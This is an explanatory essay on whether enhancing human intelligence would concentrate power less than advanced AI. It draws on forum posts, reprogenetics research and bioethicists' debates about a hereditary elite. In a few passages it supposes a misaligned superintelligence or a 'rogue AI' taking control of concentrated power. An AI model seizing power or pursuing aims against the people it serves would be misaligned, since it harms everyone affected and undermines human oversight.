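# Would making people smarter concentrate power less than advanced AI?

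## What is being compared

Human intelligence amplification, or enhancement for short, means any method of making living people more intelligent, or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) favour enhancement as an alternative. They hope that smarter people could work out how to build AI safely, or could produce the cures and inventions that others want from AI, so that nobody needs to risk building it. One fear about AI is that it might leave a few people, or the machines, in charge of everyone else. Enhancement raises the same worry, because the first people to get it would have an advantage over the rest.

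In an exchange on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, one commenter described enhancing biological humans, whom nobody can copy, as the only concrete plan that isn't inherently destabilising. Another replied that whoever invents a method will probably sell it, so rich people and rich countries will benefit first, and the politics will be much like those of a superintelligent AI that does what its makers want. The next commenter conceded the resemblance but called the problems "less extreme", with less concentration of power and less risk of misaligned aims than with AI. Someone answered that "same problems but slower" is no solution, though it does make extinction less likely. The last commenter was hopeful because the slower pace would give the technology time to become cheap, so that it would reach more people and concentrate less power.

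Nobody in the exchange says how large a gain in intelligence they mean or which method would produce it, and "less extreme" could mean several things.

### Enhancement, AGI and misalignment

Strong enhancement means raising a person's IQ by about 30 to 50 points or more, which no existing method can do. The threshold comes from *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), by a researcher who works on enhancement and writes as tsvibt, and who describes a step from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. An earlier post by the same writer, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), set a much higher bar of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. The first threshold is a gain over what a person would otherwise have been, so someone quite ordinary could receive it, while the second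 is an absolute level that would put people above everyone now alive. A country with millions of people who had gained 30 to 50 points would have different politics from a country with a few hundred people at seven standard deviations.

In tsvibt's usage, "intelligence" covers any ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck, including wisdom, good judgement and political charisma as well as mathematics and engineering. It excludes kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. In practice the word comes to mean IQ, because traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase. The definition is awkward for a question about power because it includes charisma and judgement, which help people win power, but leaves out kindness and conscientiousness, which restrain what they do with it.

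Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. OpenAI's definition, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, a long essay on AI and economic power, is more commercial: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *The Problem*, a document that calls for aggressive policy action against superintelligence, says it would probably follow soon after AI reached human-level generality. If so, strong enhancement and AGI would be comparable only briefly, because an enhanced person might match the best human minds in history, but AI would surpass them.

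A powerful agent is misaligned when its aims conflict with those of the people it affects or ought to serve. *The Problem* applies the idea to AI and describes a superintelligence with the wrong goals as lethally dangerous. An enhanced person who worked against everyone else would also be misaligned. Misalignment is separate from the concentration of power. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post that maps the ways in which AI could centralise power, mostly assumes that AI systems obey their operators. Obedient systems would not revolt, but power could still concentrate in the hands of whoever gives them orders.

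### The routes to higher intelligence

Companies already sell embryo screening. After a couple's in vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces several embryos, a company reads each embryo's DNA and computes polygenic scores, which predict a trait by summing the small effects of many genetic variants. The couple then chooses which embryo to implant. Older tests look for chromosomal abnormalities and single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis, while the new screening covers traits from heart disease to intelligence (Live Science, 2026). Orchid Health calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, the radio station WAER (2026) reports. Nucleus Genomics combines predictions of intelligence with screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

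How well screening works depends on the trait. The average person has a 30 per cent chance of getting type 2 diabetes, while a child from the lowest-risk embryo of five has a chance of about 20 per cent, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. For intelligence, the model used by Nucleus Genomics, which sells screening, projects a gap of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos (Radar Digital, *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, 2026). Even that falls well short of strong enhancement. Professional organisations call the promise of smarter and healthier children premature and reckless, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026). Parents make the choice before the child exists, and the child then needs about two decades to grow up and be able to use the gain at work or in politics.

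Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that later generations inherit the change. Screening can only choose among the embryos a couple produces, whereas editing could add variants that neither parent carries. Editing for intelligence is hard because many variants each contribute a little, so an editor would have to change a large number of them. The *Overview* suggests editing stem cells and then deriving an egg, a sperm or an embryo from an edited cell. The second step is difficult because cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and a healthy baby needs the marks of a natural egg, sperm or fertilised egg. In 2024 nobody fully understood how to produce these marks in an edited cell, and tsvibt called this the main bottleneck. So germline editing for intelligence does not work today. It would affect future children, who cannot consent, and their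 descendants, with the same wait for adulthood. Unequal access is already a concern, though. In *Optimized Offspring*, an essay on embryo editing, D'Agostino (2026) writes that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't.

Repeated selection over lab-made eggs and sperm aims at the same result without editing. The body makes eggs and sperm through a cell division called meiosis, which shuffles each parent's chromosomes so that every egg and sperm carries a different mix of variants. If scientists could induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could pick the cells with the best polygenic scores, combine them, and repeat the process for several generations with no child born in between. The *Overview* estimates, very roughly, that this would take a few months and $100,000 and could raise the polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations.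 The score captures only part of what makes people differ in IQ, so tsvibt expects about a third of the rise to appear in the person, or some 50 IQ points. As of 2024, scientists had yet to develop this kind of meiosis, and the problem of the chemical marks applies here too. The method would act on future children, who would still have to grow up after the months of laboratory work.

Gene editing in adult brains would avoid that wait. A doctor would deliver an editing tool into a consenting adult's brain cells to change gene variants to ones associated with higher IQ. This does not work today either. Delivery is difficult, the tools damage DNA, and many cells would never receive the edits. The edits would also come too late for much of the benefit, because some of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults and the brain's early learning windows have closed. The *Overview* optimistically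 caps the gain at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would still count as strong enhancement.

Implants place electrodes in the brain to read signals from neurons and write signals back. No existing implant makes a healthy person markedly more intelligent. According to the *Overview*, current devices have fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million, though that figure is a guess. The *Overview* also pointed out that electrodes kill more neurons than they record. It is also unclear what the brain should connect to. A computer would need software whose output a mind could use as part of its own thinking, and *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on this approach, has no good answer yet for which algorithm could greatly boost thinking and still leave people able to introspect. Another idea is to link distant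 regions of one brain, or the brains of two people, and let the neurons adapt to the connection. Like gene editing in adults, an implant would act on people who can use the gain within their own careers, some of whom may already have money, political office or an army.

Implants also make enhancement harder to distinguish from AI. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025), a theoretical paper, assumes that people truly consent only to what their own brains have processed. In this model, the attached machine can grow without limit, but the brain can exchange only so much information with it, so the capacity for real consent does not grow. Kitamura proposes adding lab-grown brain tissue, at some risk to the wearer's sense of identity. The model is crude, and its conclusions follow almost directly from its assumptions.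 Still, past some point the machine does most of the processing, and the wearer begins to resemble the owner of an AI system.

Brain emulation means running a detailed computer copy of a particular human brain, which nobody can currently do. The *Overview* reports that, as of 2024, researchers partly understood what happens in a neuron within a second but understood almost nothing about the slower processes, which thinking also needs. A working emulation would be usable at once, at whatever speed the hardware allowed, and its operator could copy it. The person scanned would be no smarter than before. So for questions about power, emulation is more like AI than like the biological routes, despite its human origin. The *Overview* adds that even a partial success could be a major advance towards AGI, and that the copy's values might drift from human ones.

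Removing lead from children's surroundings also counts as enhancement, since it protects their intelligence, and it already works. The *Overview* treats it as an obvious priority but sets it aside because it would do little to raise the highest level of intelligence that humanity can reach. That isn't a drawback if the concern is the spread of power, because the gain goes to large numbers of children and their parents don't have to buy it.

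### Measuring the concentration of power

Power is concentrated when a few people or institutions can decide important matters without the consent or help of others. Comparing how much two technologies concentrate power requires asking how few hold it, how much they can do without anyone else, and how long the arrangement lasts.

The number of holders of power is the easiest part to put figures on. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with the same title as the LessWrong post, gives a baseline. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. The three richest men are together worth over $1 trillion. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. A technology that raised one company's share of world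 income from under 1 per cent to that of a large country would concentrate power on any reading. But income is only a rough measure of power, since a general or a party secretary may have a great deal of power and a modest salary.

Independence from others is harder to measure. One way is to count how many people would have to refuse to cooperate before a decision failed. A dictator needs soldiers, tax officials and engineers, and a mutiny or a general strike can bring him down. AGI could reduce that dependence because, by definition, it could do much of the work that such people do. An enhanced ruler would still need them because he could not do all their work himself.

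Duration matters because people can correct a bad distribution of power if it doesn't last. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of "extreme and hard-to-reverse" concentration and recommends putting institutions and policies in place beforehand to prevent it. The extreme case is usually called lock-in, where a distribution of power or a set of values becomes very hard to change.

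These measures can rank the same cases differently. A hereditary upper class of ten million people might depend on everyone else's labour and keep its position for three centuries, while a junta of ten officers might depend on the army's continued loyalty and lose power within a year. Two people could agree on every fact about enhancement and still disagree on whether it concentrates power less than AI, because one is measuring how many people hold power and the other how long they hold it.

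### Who would hold it

Power from either technology could go to the developer, to a state, or to the enhanced people or AI systems themselves, and it may later change hands. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, another LessWrong post, doubts that those who begin with concentrated influence over AI would keep control of it. A power-hungry politician, an unscrupulous executive or a rogue AI would all have reason to take it from them, and a small group may be easier to corrupt or coerce than a large one.

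How much power the developer of an enhancement keeps depends on the method. A fertility company sells its service once, and the child grows up owing it nothing, whereas the maker of an implant might keep control of software inside its customers' heads. A state could forbid enhancement, pay for it or impose it, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* mentions that regimes that force people to be enhanced might go on to coerce them in other ways. The same post considers how a large early group of enhanced people might form a fairly close community, check one another's mistakes less than strangers would, and receive more trust from society than they had earned. This could happen without anyone planning it. If the enhanced people or the AI systems hold the power, the danger depends on whether their aims are misaligned, but loyal and well-aligned servants may be what allows a company or government that holds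 power to do without everyone else.

### Two versions of the question

People often combine two questions when they ask whether enhancement or AI concentrates power more. The first is whether a given amount of intelligence is safer in human minds than in AI systems. Suppose that a thousand AI systems and a thousand people have the same abilities. The AI systems have an owner who can copy them and run them day and night, while the people own themselves, take twenty years to raise and can resign. The LessWrong commenter who stressed that nobody can copy biological humans was addressing this question.

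The other question is how the two technologies compare as they are likely to arrive, and in that case their capabilities are far from equal. Hadshar writes that many people believe the leading AI projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within the next decade. In the comments under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, guesses about how long strong enhancement will take range from five or ten years, if well funded, to about fifty. The shorter estimate excludes the time the children need to grow up. The remark "same problems but slower" is about this second question.

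The answers can differ. Enhancement might seem to concentrate power only slightly because it was weak or arrived late, which would reveal little about what a stronger version would do. Or it might be much safer than AGI of comparable strength, yet make no difference because AGI had settled the distribution of power before the first enhanced child left school. Policy also matters, since enhancement may depend on AGI being delayed. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with proposing enhancement as a main way out of the danger from AGI, and notes that the proposal assumes such a delay.

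Much also depends on open access, meaning that enhancement is available to nearly everyone who wants it, whatever their wealth. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes open access because picking the recipients would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. In the earlier post, tsvibt explicitly makes the claim that enhancement would spread power conditional on wide availability. The assumption suits the question in those posts, which is whether enhancement makes a catastrophe from AI more or less likely. But when the question is who ends up with power, it assumes a large part of the answer, so it needs its own evidence. A like-for-like comparison that assumes open access to enhancement should also assume it for AI, and consider a world in which nearly everyone can use an AGI.

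## The case that enhancement would spread power more widely

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) makes the fullest argument that enhancement would spread power. He is a mathematician who worked for seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep AI from destroying humanity. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he came to think no one alive, himself included, was clever enough to work out how to do this. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos.

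His post *HIA and X-risk part 1* is mainly about the risk from AGI, and the spread of power is one step in its argument. The idea behind every step is that empowering people is good. People who understand more and can do more are better at meeting their own needs and helping others, and they invent further ways of empowering each other. He admits exceptions, such as cigarette sellers, who would presumably sell more if they were cleverer.

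### Majorities and the minorities they restrain

In tsvibt's view, large moral majorities usually restrain the people who deviate from them, for better or worse. If only a few people have a technology that makes its users much more capable, a minority that already wants to break the rules might use it to get around them, or users who start out law-abiding might begin to deviate later. If nearly everyone has it, inspectors, journalists and voters become more capable too, and the majority gets better at restraining deviants. The majority may also form better opinions about what is right. So enhancement would spread power if it is widely available, a condition he emphasizes.

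Hadshar warns that AI systems could displace human workers and leave most people with much less economic and political power. Enhancement, by contrast, would make the workers themselves more capable, and nobody could copy or own them.

Equal gains do not obviously favour the majority. If everyone gains 30 IQ points, the tax evader gains as much as the tax inspector, and the majority comes out ahead only if intelligence helps enforcement at least as much as evasion. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects reasons to think enhancement might do harm, raises this doubt about the regulation of AI research. Regulation takes legwork, negotiation and time for people to absorb a danger, and more intelligence speeds these up less than it speeds up research. Past some threshold, researchers might escape the regulators, as happens with tax evasion and pirated media. tsvibt warns that he does not believe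 everything in the post, but this worry bears directly on his argument about majorities. Enhancement might help the majority more against an ordinary power grab, which often succeeds because people notice it too late or fail to organise against it, since smarter citizens should be better at noticing and organising.

Timing is another difficulty, because the methods most likely to work act on embryos. With open access, every new child could have the enhancement, but almost no adults would. In a country where half the adults are over 48, enhanced people would be a minority of voters for the first 48 years, even if every family took part from the start. They would at least come from every social class, and for much of that time older people would hold most of the senior jobs.

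### Reasons for assuming open access

The argument therefore depends on who gets enhancement, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons for assuming that nearly everyone could. Whoever develops an effective method has a strong moral reason to share it, though not an absolute duty to do so at once. Withholding it would also cause a lot of justified conflict, so in many scenarios nobody could be very selective about who gets it. Both reasons are stronger for reprogenetics, technologies that let parents influence their future children's genes, which tsvibt considers the most likely route to strong enhancement. Parents already use embryo screening to lower their children's risk of disease, and he thinks this gives society a strong claim to equal access once the expensive early development is over.

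He also assumes open access because he thinks it makes his case harder to defend. He cannot then suppose that only good people become cleverer, so if enhancement still lowers the risk from AGI, the conclusion is more secure. But open access makes it easier to answer the worry that enhancement would create an elite. The moral and political reasons for the assumption show only that hand-picking the recipients would be wrong and difficult, and a high price could still exclude most people.

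Elsewhere tsvibt treats wide access as something to work for. Under *New cause area* (2026), his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, one commenter objected that tsvibt isn't in charge of society and won't have much say in how people use the technology. He replied that it should be cheap, legal, safe and applicable to anyone, "so that there isn't siloing into some small class", and that he wants a liberal, diverse democracy to develop it first. Investors may have more say than he does. Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and other backers of genetic start-ups are also heavily invested in AI, according to Mother Jones, and because American law bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, private investors decide the direction of that research. Owning a clinic also gives them a say in its prices, though not control over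 the children.

*Genomic emancipation*, an essay by tsvibt on LessWrong, describes the society he hopes for. Anyone who wanted greater general ability could gain it, and special talents would become more varied, without society dividing into haves and have-nots. Over time, people would be limited less by bad luck in their genes and more by the upper limits of human biology. He presents this as a possible future, not a forecast. If human biology does set such a limit, early users could not stay ahead forever by buying more enhancement, and later users could catch up.

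### Abundance and good ideas

If enhancement made people less inclined to build AGI, it would also prevent whatever concentration of power AGI would have caused. According to tsvibt, the main stated case for AGI is that it would bring cures, longer lives, cheap housing and food, scientific discoveries and entertainment. Millions of human geniuses could supply these too, so there would be less reason to gamble on AGI, and people who wanted to build it for other reasons would find it harder to justify in public. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties, and fewer people would feel driven to seize power from a society that was visibly improving. As evidence, he points to the last few centuries, in which health, leisure and liberty have grown, perhaps because of material abundance.

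Commenters on *New cause area* doubted that abundance would remove the motive for building AGI. One wrote that people are trying to make AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and available much sooner than the cleverest possible humans. Another thought society was unlikely to give up AGI if AGI could arrive first. In reply, tsvibt said he was quite uncertain about this and would like to know more about why people pursue AGI. The doubts seem right about companies and governments. A government that wants AGI to gain an advantage over a rival will still want it after its hospitals improve. The argument that abundance would reduce interest in AGI is stronger for the public, whose support may depend on the promised cures.

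tsvibt also argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones, so that added intelligence helps good projects more. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon must know where to cut and what to do next. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to draw usable energy from it. Many good projects also allow only one or two attempts, so people have to think them through in advance. One of his examples is designing a government that will keep the United States prosperous and beneficial to humanity for a century. There is only one US government, and it changes slowly.

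This argument is persuasive about accidents but less so about deliberate seizures of power. A lasting dictatorship is also hard to achieve. The dictator needs loyal officers, accurate information and a plan for succession, and most plotters who fail don't get a second attempt. If intelligence is especially useful for hard projects that must work the first time, it would help conspirators as well as people writing a constitution.

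### The reversal test

tsvibt also defends raising intelligence more generally, using an argument from philosophy. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. It cites a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers had reliable service and others had poor service at a lower price. In each group about 60 per cent chose what they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose what the other group had.

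The test applies to anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall. If they think decreasing it would also be bad, they believe the present level is better than anything nearby, and they should explain why. Most quantities could take many values, only a few of which are best, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Applying the test to intelligence, tsvibt argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction and that today's level is unlikely to be ideal, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. He adds that this is not really a proof.

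The same reasoning applies to power if everyone's intelligence changes together, since it is hard to see why a duller population would share power more evenly. The argument is much weaker if only some people gain. Bostrom and Ord consider an enhancement that only the wealthy can afford, and ask whether the world would improve if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage instead. They expect most people to say no. They also ask whether it would have been better to teach nobody to read when only elites had schooling. But these questions are about what is best overall. Someone concerned only with the spread of power could consistently answer that slightly duller rich people would have slightly less of an advantage. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord concede that the test has a limit. Raising or lowering the welfare of a person at the average makes society less equal, so that person's current level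 is the best one for equality. The test therefore does not remove the need for open access.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* contains an objection that applies even when everyone gains. Institutions, including whatever ability they have to regulate dangerous technologies, have adapted to people as they are. A fast change would take institutions outside the conditions they are used to, and they would fall further behind because they would be bad at using the extra intelligence. If so, there is a reason the present level of intelligence might be the best one, and an objection must give such a reason to pass the reversal test.

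Bostrom and Ord treat problems of this kind as transition costs. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula and governments their tax codes, but only once, while the benefits would be permanent. To account for these costs, they describe a town where poisoned water causes mild brain damage. The townspeople take a permanent gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison, after allowing for the disruption of adjusting to it.

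That is a good reply for small gains. However, the brain damage in the story is mild, and according to another footnote, the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point. Strong enhancement would be a very large change. The reply also assumes that the harm from the transition happens only once. If a group used the confusion to entrench itself, the harm could last as long as the benefits, which is the danger of lock-in.

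The objection is a stronger argument against rapid enhancement than against enhancement itself, and tsvibt's answer is to start early. In *Genomic emancipation* he argues that many of the potential dangers come from shocks to society. If society holds back while knowledge of genes and stem cells accumulates, somebody will eventually apply it all at once. Until then, wealthy and powerful people who can get around the rules have a head start. Using the weaker methods first would let society find the problems one at a time.

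### A small enhanced team

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares instead propose enhancing researchers so that they can solve alignment, the problem of giving AI aims that fit with human ones. They believe the problem can be solved, but that today's researchers cannot reliably distinguish a real solution from one that only looks good, much as alchemists could not tell that their methods would never make gold. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and correct for them. They write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" and also of a large number of researchers working for years or decades, and in both cases the AI companies would have to shut down first.

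If enhancement were open to everyone, a person who misused it would face millions of others with the same gain. The team, by contrast, would be the only people allowed to work towards superintelligence, and someone else would have to enforce the ban on the rest of the world. The team's power would come more from this exclusive permission than from their IQ, and whoever directed them would share it. If they succeeded, the aims they gave the superintelligence could determine who holds power for a very long time.

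Yudkowsky and Soares call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab by enhanced people. They think the danger is manageable if those people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They claim only that this is more feasible than controlling a superintelligence with an alien mind, since enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

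The first safeguard is hard to combine with genetic engineering. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic, so the organisers would have to enhance adults, which no existing method can do, or recruit from a larger group of enhanced people after they had grown up. The safeguard also conflicts with *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where tsvibt rules out any defence of enhancement that relies on giving it only to morally good people. Recruiting from a population with open access to enhancement would avoid both problems and leave many equally clever people outside the team who could check its work. Without them, the institution's overseers would have to judge experts much more intelligent than themselves.

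### A close-knit first generation

Even with open access, the first enhanced people might form the close community that *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns about, and act as a bloc. They might make the same mistakes at the same time, or go into AI research in large numbers instead of spreading across many fields. As the cleverest people, they might also overestimate their own judgement, including about when it is acceptable to break the rules. If society trusted them too much, they could persuade it to allow AGI.

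*HIA and X-risk part 1* presents some sources of these dangers as benefits. In it, tsvibt speculates that very bright children who lack peers are drawn to powerful projects they can pursue alone and without permission, and that growing up among many others like them would make them more willing to work with the rest of humanity. He also hopes that AI researchers would lose heart if large numbers of obviously smarter people told them to stop. But friendships among the enhanced could produce a clique, and if the public deferred to them, they would have influence whether or not they were right.

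In *Genomic emancipation* he accepts that the enhanced and unenhanced might come into conflict even if the technology were widely available, and that it would be better to wait if the conflict were likely to be extreme enough. He is not very worried because, as he explains in *New cause area*, enhanced children would come from different backgrounds and their abilities would overlap with everyone else's. That is plausible for the small gains available now. A 2019 calculation cited by Mother Jones put the average gain from screening five embryos at 2.5 IQ points, which nobody would notice in a classroom, but a gain of 50 points would be much harder to overlook.

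## The case that enhancement would create a hereditary elite

Philosophers and scientists have debated the genetic modification of people since the 1970s, well before anyone proposed enhancement as a way to avoid AGI, and many of them feared that it would concentrate power. These critics argue that if access weren't open to everyone, rich parents would buy enhancement first and their children would pass the advantage on. After enough generations, the upper class would be biologically different from everyone else. Such an elite might be unusually hard to remove, because a revolution can confiscate land and abolish titles but can't take away people's genes.

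### The GenRich and the Naturals

The Princeton geneticist Lee Silver (1998) imagines the United States in 2350 in *It's not the meek who will inherit*, an extract from his book *Remaking Eden*. A tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", carry genes designed in a laboratory, and the rest are "Naturals". The GenRich control the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. Naturals work as labourers or in low-paid services, and their state schools teach them only the skills those jobs require.

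In the story, the hereditary elite emerges without anyone planning it. A bright 21st-century scientist selects and enhances embryos to have brighter children, those children do the same, and each generation adds new synthetic genes to the ones it inherited. Some Natural families can afford to join the GenRich during the next two centuries, but the gap between the classes grows and movement between them almost stops. GenRich parents press their children not to "dilute" their expensive genes by marrying Naturals. Eventually, sociologists discover that 90 per cent of mixed couples are infertile, and biologists predict that the classes will become separate species.

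The separate species are the least plausible part of Silver's scenario. Editing for intelligence could use variants that many people already have, and carriers of those variants have no difficulty having children with non-carriers. Silver's timetable was also too short. He expected scientists to identify every human gene within a decade and to work out what each one does within another decade or two, by 2028 at the latest, and editing for intelligence still does not work. A hereditary elite could still form later and without new species, but it would require the same families to keep buying a large gain in intelligence, attend separate schools and rarely marry outsiders.

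Silver thinks governments could not prevent this. Anyone with enough money can buy the instruments and chemicals for a reproductive clinic, which could be the size of a small business, whereas a nuclear weapon costs billions of dollars and requires materials that states control. If one country banned enhancement, customers would go to another. Henry Greely, a bioethicist whom D'Agostino interviewed, estimates that a couple of million dollars would pay for a facility that could make a few germline edits, and he considers international regulation "with teeth" almost impossible. A national ban could therefore give the rich the head start that tsvibt worries about, although a few hundred enhanced children would be a much weaker ruling class than an enhanced tenth of the population.

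Martschenko and Trejo make a more cautious version of the argument in *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'*, an extract from their book *What We Inherit* (2026). They think that, for most traits, the screening companies sell now gives customers almost nothing for their money. But they expect polygenic scores to become more accurate over the coming decades, and they worry about what happens if only people who can afford IVF benefit. Working-class children in the United States are already nearly twice as likely as upper-class children to drop out of high school. If rich parents could also reduce their children's risk of dyslexia and attention disorders, the gap would widen. The scores work best for people of European ancestry, so the new division could be racial as well as economic. Martschenko and Trejo reject the claim in *The Bell Curve*, a 1994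 book, that genetic differences have naturally emerged between rich and poor Americans. But they fear that embryo selection could create such differences artificially, and that these would then accumulate.

A purchased genetic advantage is worth most in a society that rewards ability. Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025) review research on genes and social class in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*. Genetic differences accounted for 5 per cent of the differences in education among European women born between 1900 and 1909, and 58 per cent among those born in the 1980s, possibly because schools improved and barriers fell. Extra intelligence could therefore do far more for a girl's schooling today than it would have done for most girls in 1910. Fairer schools would give rich parents more reason to pay for enhancement.

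The same review mentions Michael Young's satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), in which an aristocracy of talent replaces the aristocracy of birth. Chance works against that outcome, because some children of successful parents have less talent than their parents and some children of poor parents have more, which helps people move between classes. Embryo screening would let rich parents lower their odds of having a less talented child, while everyone else would still rely on chance. With the small gains available now, chance would still matter far more than screening, but strong enhancement could outweigh it.

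### Benefits to people without enhancement

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher at Duke University, is more hopeful about who would gain, arguing in *Beyond Humanity?* that people with greater abilities benefit others as well as themselves. Anomaly's review of the book (2012) gives the example of a world with more people as creative as Albert Einstein or Steve Jobs, in which trade and the spread of ideas would make many people better off without making others worse off. Some enhancements also become more valuable as more people have them. A person with a stronger immune system is less likely to catch a disease or pass it on, so even neighbours with weak immune systems are safer. Buchanan also counts literacy as a cognitive enhancement, according to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, and literacy long ago spread beyond the elites who first had it.

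This is a good argument about welfare, but someone can live longer because of a GenRich scientist's discovery and still have no say in how the country is run. Positions of power are also scarce in a way that medicines are not. If an enhanced candidate becomes prime minister, nobody else can hold the post, and useful inventions by enhanced people don't give the losing candidates any power in return.

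Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, treat domination and exclusion as injustices even when nobody is poor. They cite *Our Posthuman Future*, a 2002 book by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, to support the worry that the first people able to afford genetic enhancement would be those who already benefit from injustice. They also imagine that most people gain greatly in thinking, communication and coordination, and use these gains to cooperate in a new and extremely productive way. People without the gains might be unable to take part, or able to do so only badly. They would be "the newly disabled", like a wheelchair user outside a courthouse that has only steps.

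In this example, unlike the usual picture, the enhanced are the majority. Wide access would prevent rule by a small elite, but it could leave the unenhanced minority with less power than they have today. That minority would include people whose parents had refused enhancement, people born too early for it, and people who could not pay. The example depends on strong enhancement, since a gain of a few IQ points would not create a form of work that other people couldn't follow.

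Buchanan has another answer, which applies to drugs that improve memory or attention. Such drugs may help people with poor memories much more than people whose memories are already good, and they become cheap once their patents expire, so they might eventually narrow the gap between people's natural abilities. Anomaly accepts this but doubts that it is enough. Small differences in intelligence can already bring large gains in wealth and opportunity. If the technology advances quickly from an unequal start, the gap can keep widening even though every drug eventually reaches the poor, because the rich will have moved on to something better. Buchanan's answer is also weaker for methods that act on embryos, because people born before those methods become cheap can never receive them, whereas adults can start taking a drug when its price falls.

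Buchanan, Cole and Keohane propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, set up by treaty, to make useful inventions spread faster. It would award prizes and grants, but its main power would be to authorise compulsory licences, which let other firms make a patented product without the owner's consent. If a product was spreading too slowly, the institute would warn the company privately, then publicly, and authorise licences only as a last resort. The licences would last between one and perhaps ten years and apply only in countries where access was a problem. The company would receive a fair price, but less than its monopoly profits. Decisions would be made by an assembly of perhaps 32 members, with equal numbers from rich countries, developing countries, non-governmental organisations and innovating firms, and no group would have a veto.

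Anomaly calls the plan quixotic, mainly because its burden would fall on a handful of firms in a few powerful countries. The plan also addresses only high prices caused by patents. A compulsory licence could lower the price of a patented drug or editing tool, but much of the cost of embryo screening is the cost of IVF, which is decades old and expensive for other reasons. The institute's designers intend it to act only where a licence would remove the obstacle, so where the obstacle is the cost of doctors and clinics, somebody would still have to pay for them.

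### Enhancements that go out of date

Governments could pay for enhancement, as they already do for schools and vaccines, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this would cost more than people expect. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), he compares enhancement with consumer electronics, where the price of any given feature falls but the price of the newest model stays roughly the same. If enhancement improved at a similar pace, the version a government gave everyone would look dated within five years. To keep citizens equal, the government would have to update the whole population every few years.

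People enhanced as embryos could not buy later improvements to those enhancements, however rich they were, because nobody can update the genes a person was born with. In *Yesterday's Child*, Sparrow (2019) imagines that children conceived in 2035 have significantly better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and that children conceived in 2040 have better ones still. Employers prefer the newest cohort, and people become socially divided by when they were enhanced. At present, people may spend 20 or 30 years at their peak relative to others. Sparrow suggests that this period could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, after which they would gradually lose their place in economic and political life.

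Fast progress in enhancement would make a hereditary elite less secure if the state paid for everyone, because each enhanced generation would find it harder to stay on top by ability alone. A bus driver's child born in 2050 would be more able than a billionaire's child born in 2030. But the billionaire's child would have had time to acquire property and office, and could use both to keep cleverer young people out. If the state didn't pay, fast progress would make the elite more secure, because families that already had money would buy each new version first. Their older members would fall behind their own grandchildren, but the family would not lose power.

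Sparrow acknowledges that this argument depends on how quickly enhancement technology improves. If people had three or four decades before younger rivals overtook them, life would be close to what it is now, and he thinks they might consider enhancement worth that drawback. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, a critical reply, notes that some authors doubt that gene editing will advance rapidly. Sparrow also has doubts, but he points out that without rapid progress, genetic enhancement is unlikely to arrive for several decades. In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher agrees that supporters of enhancement must address rapid obsolescence, though he does not think it settles the case against them.

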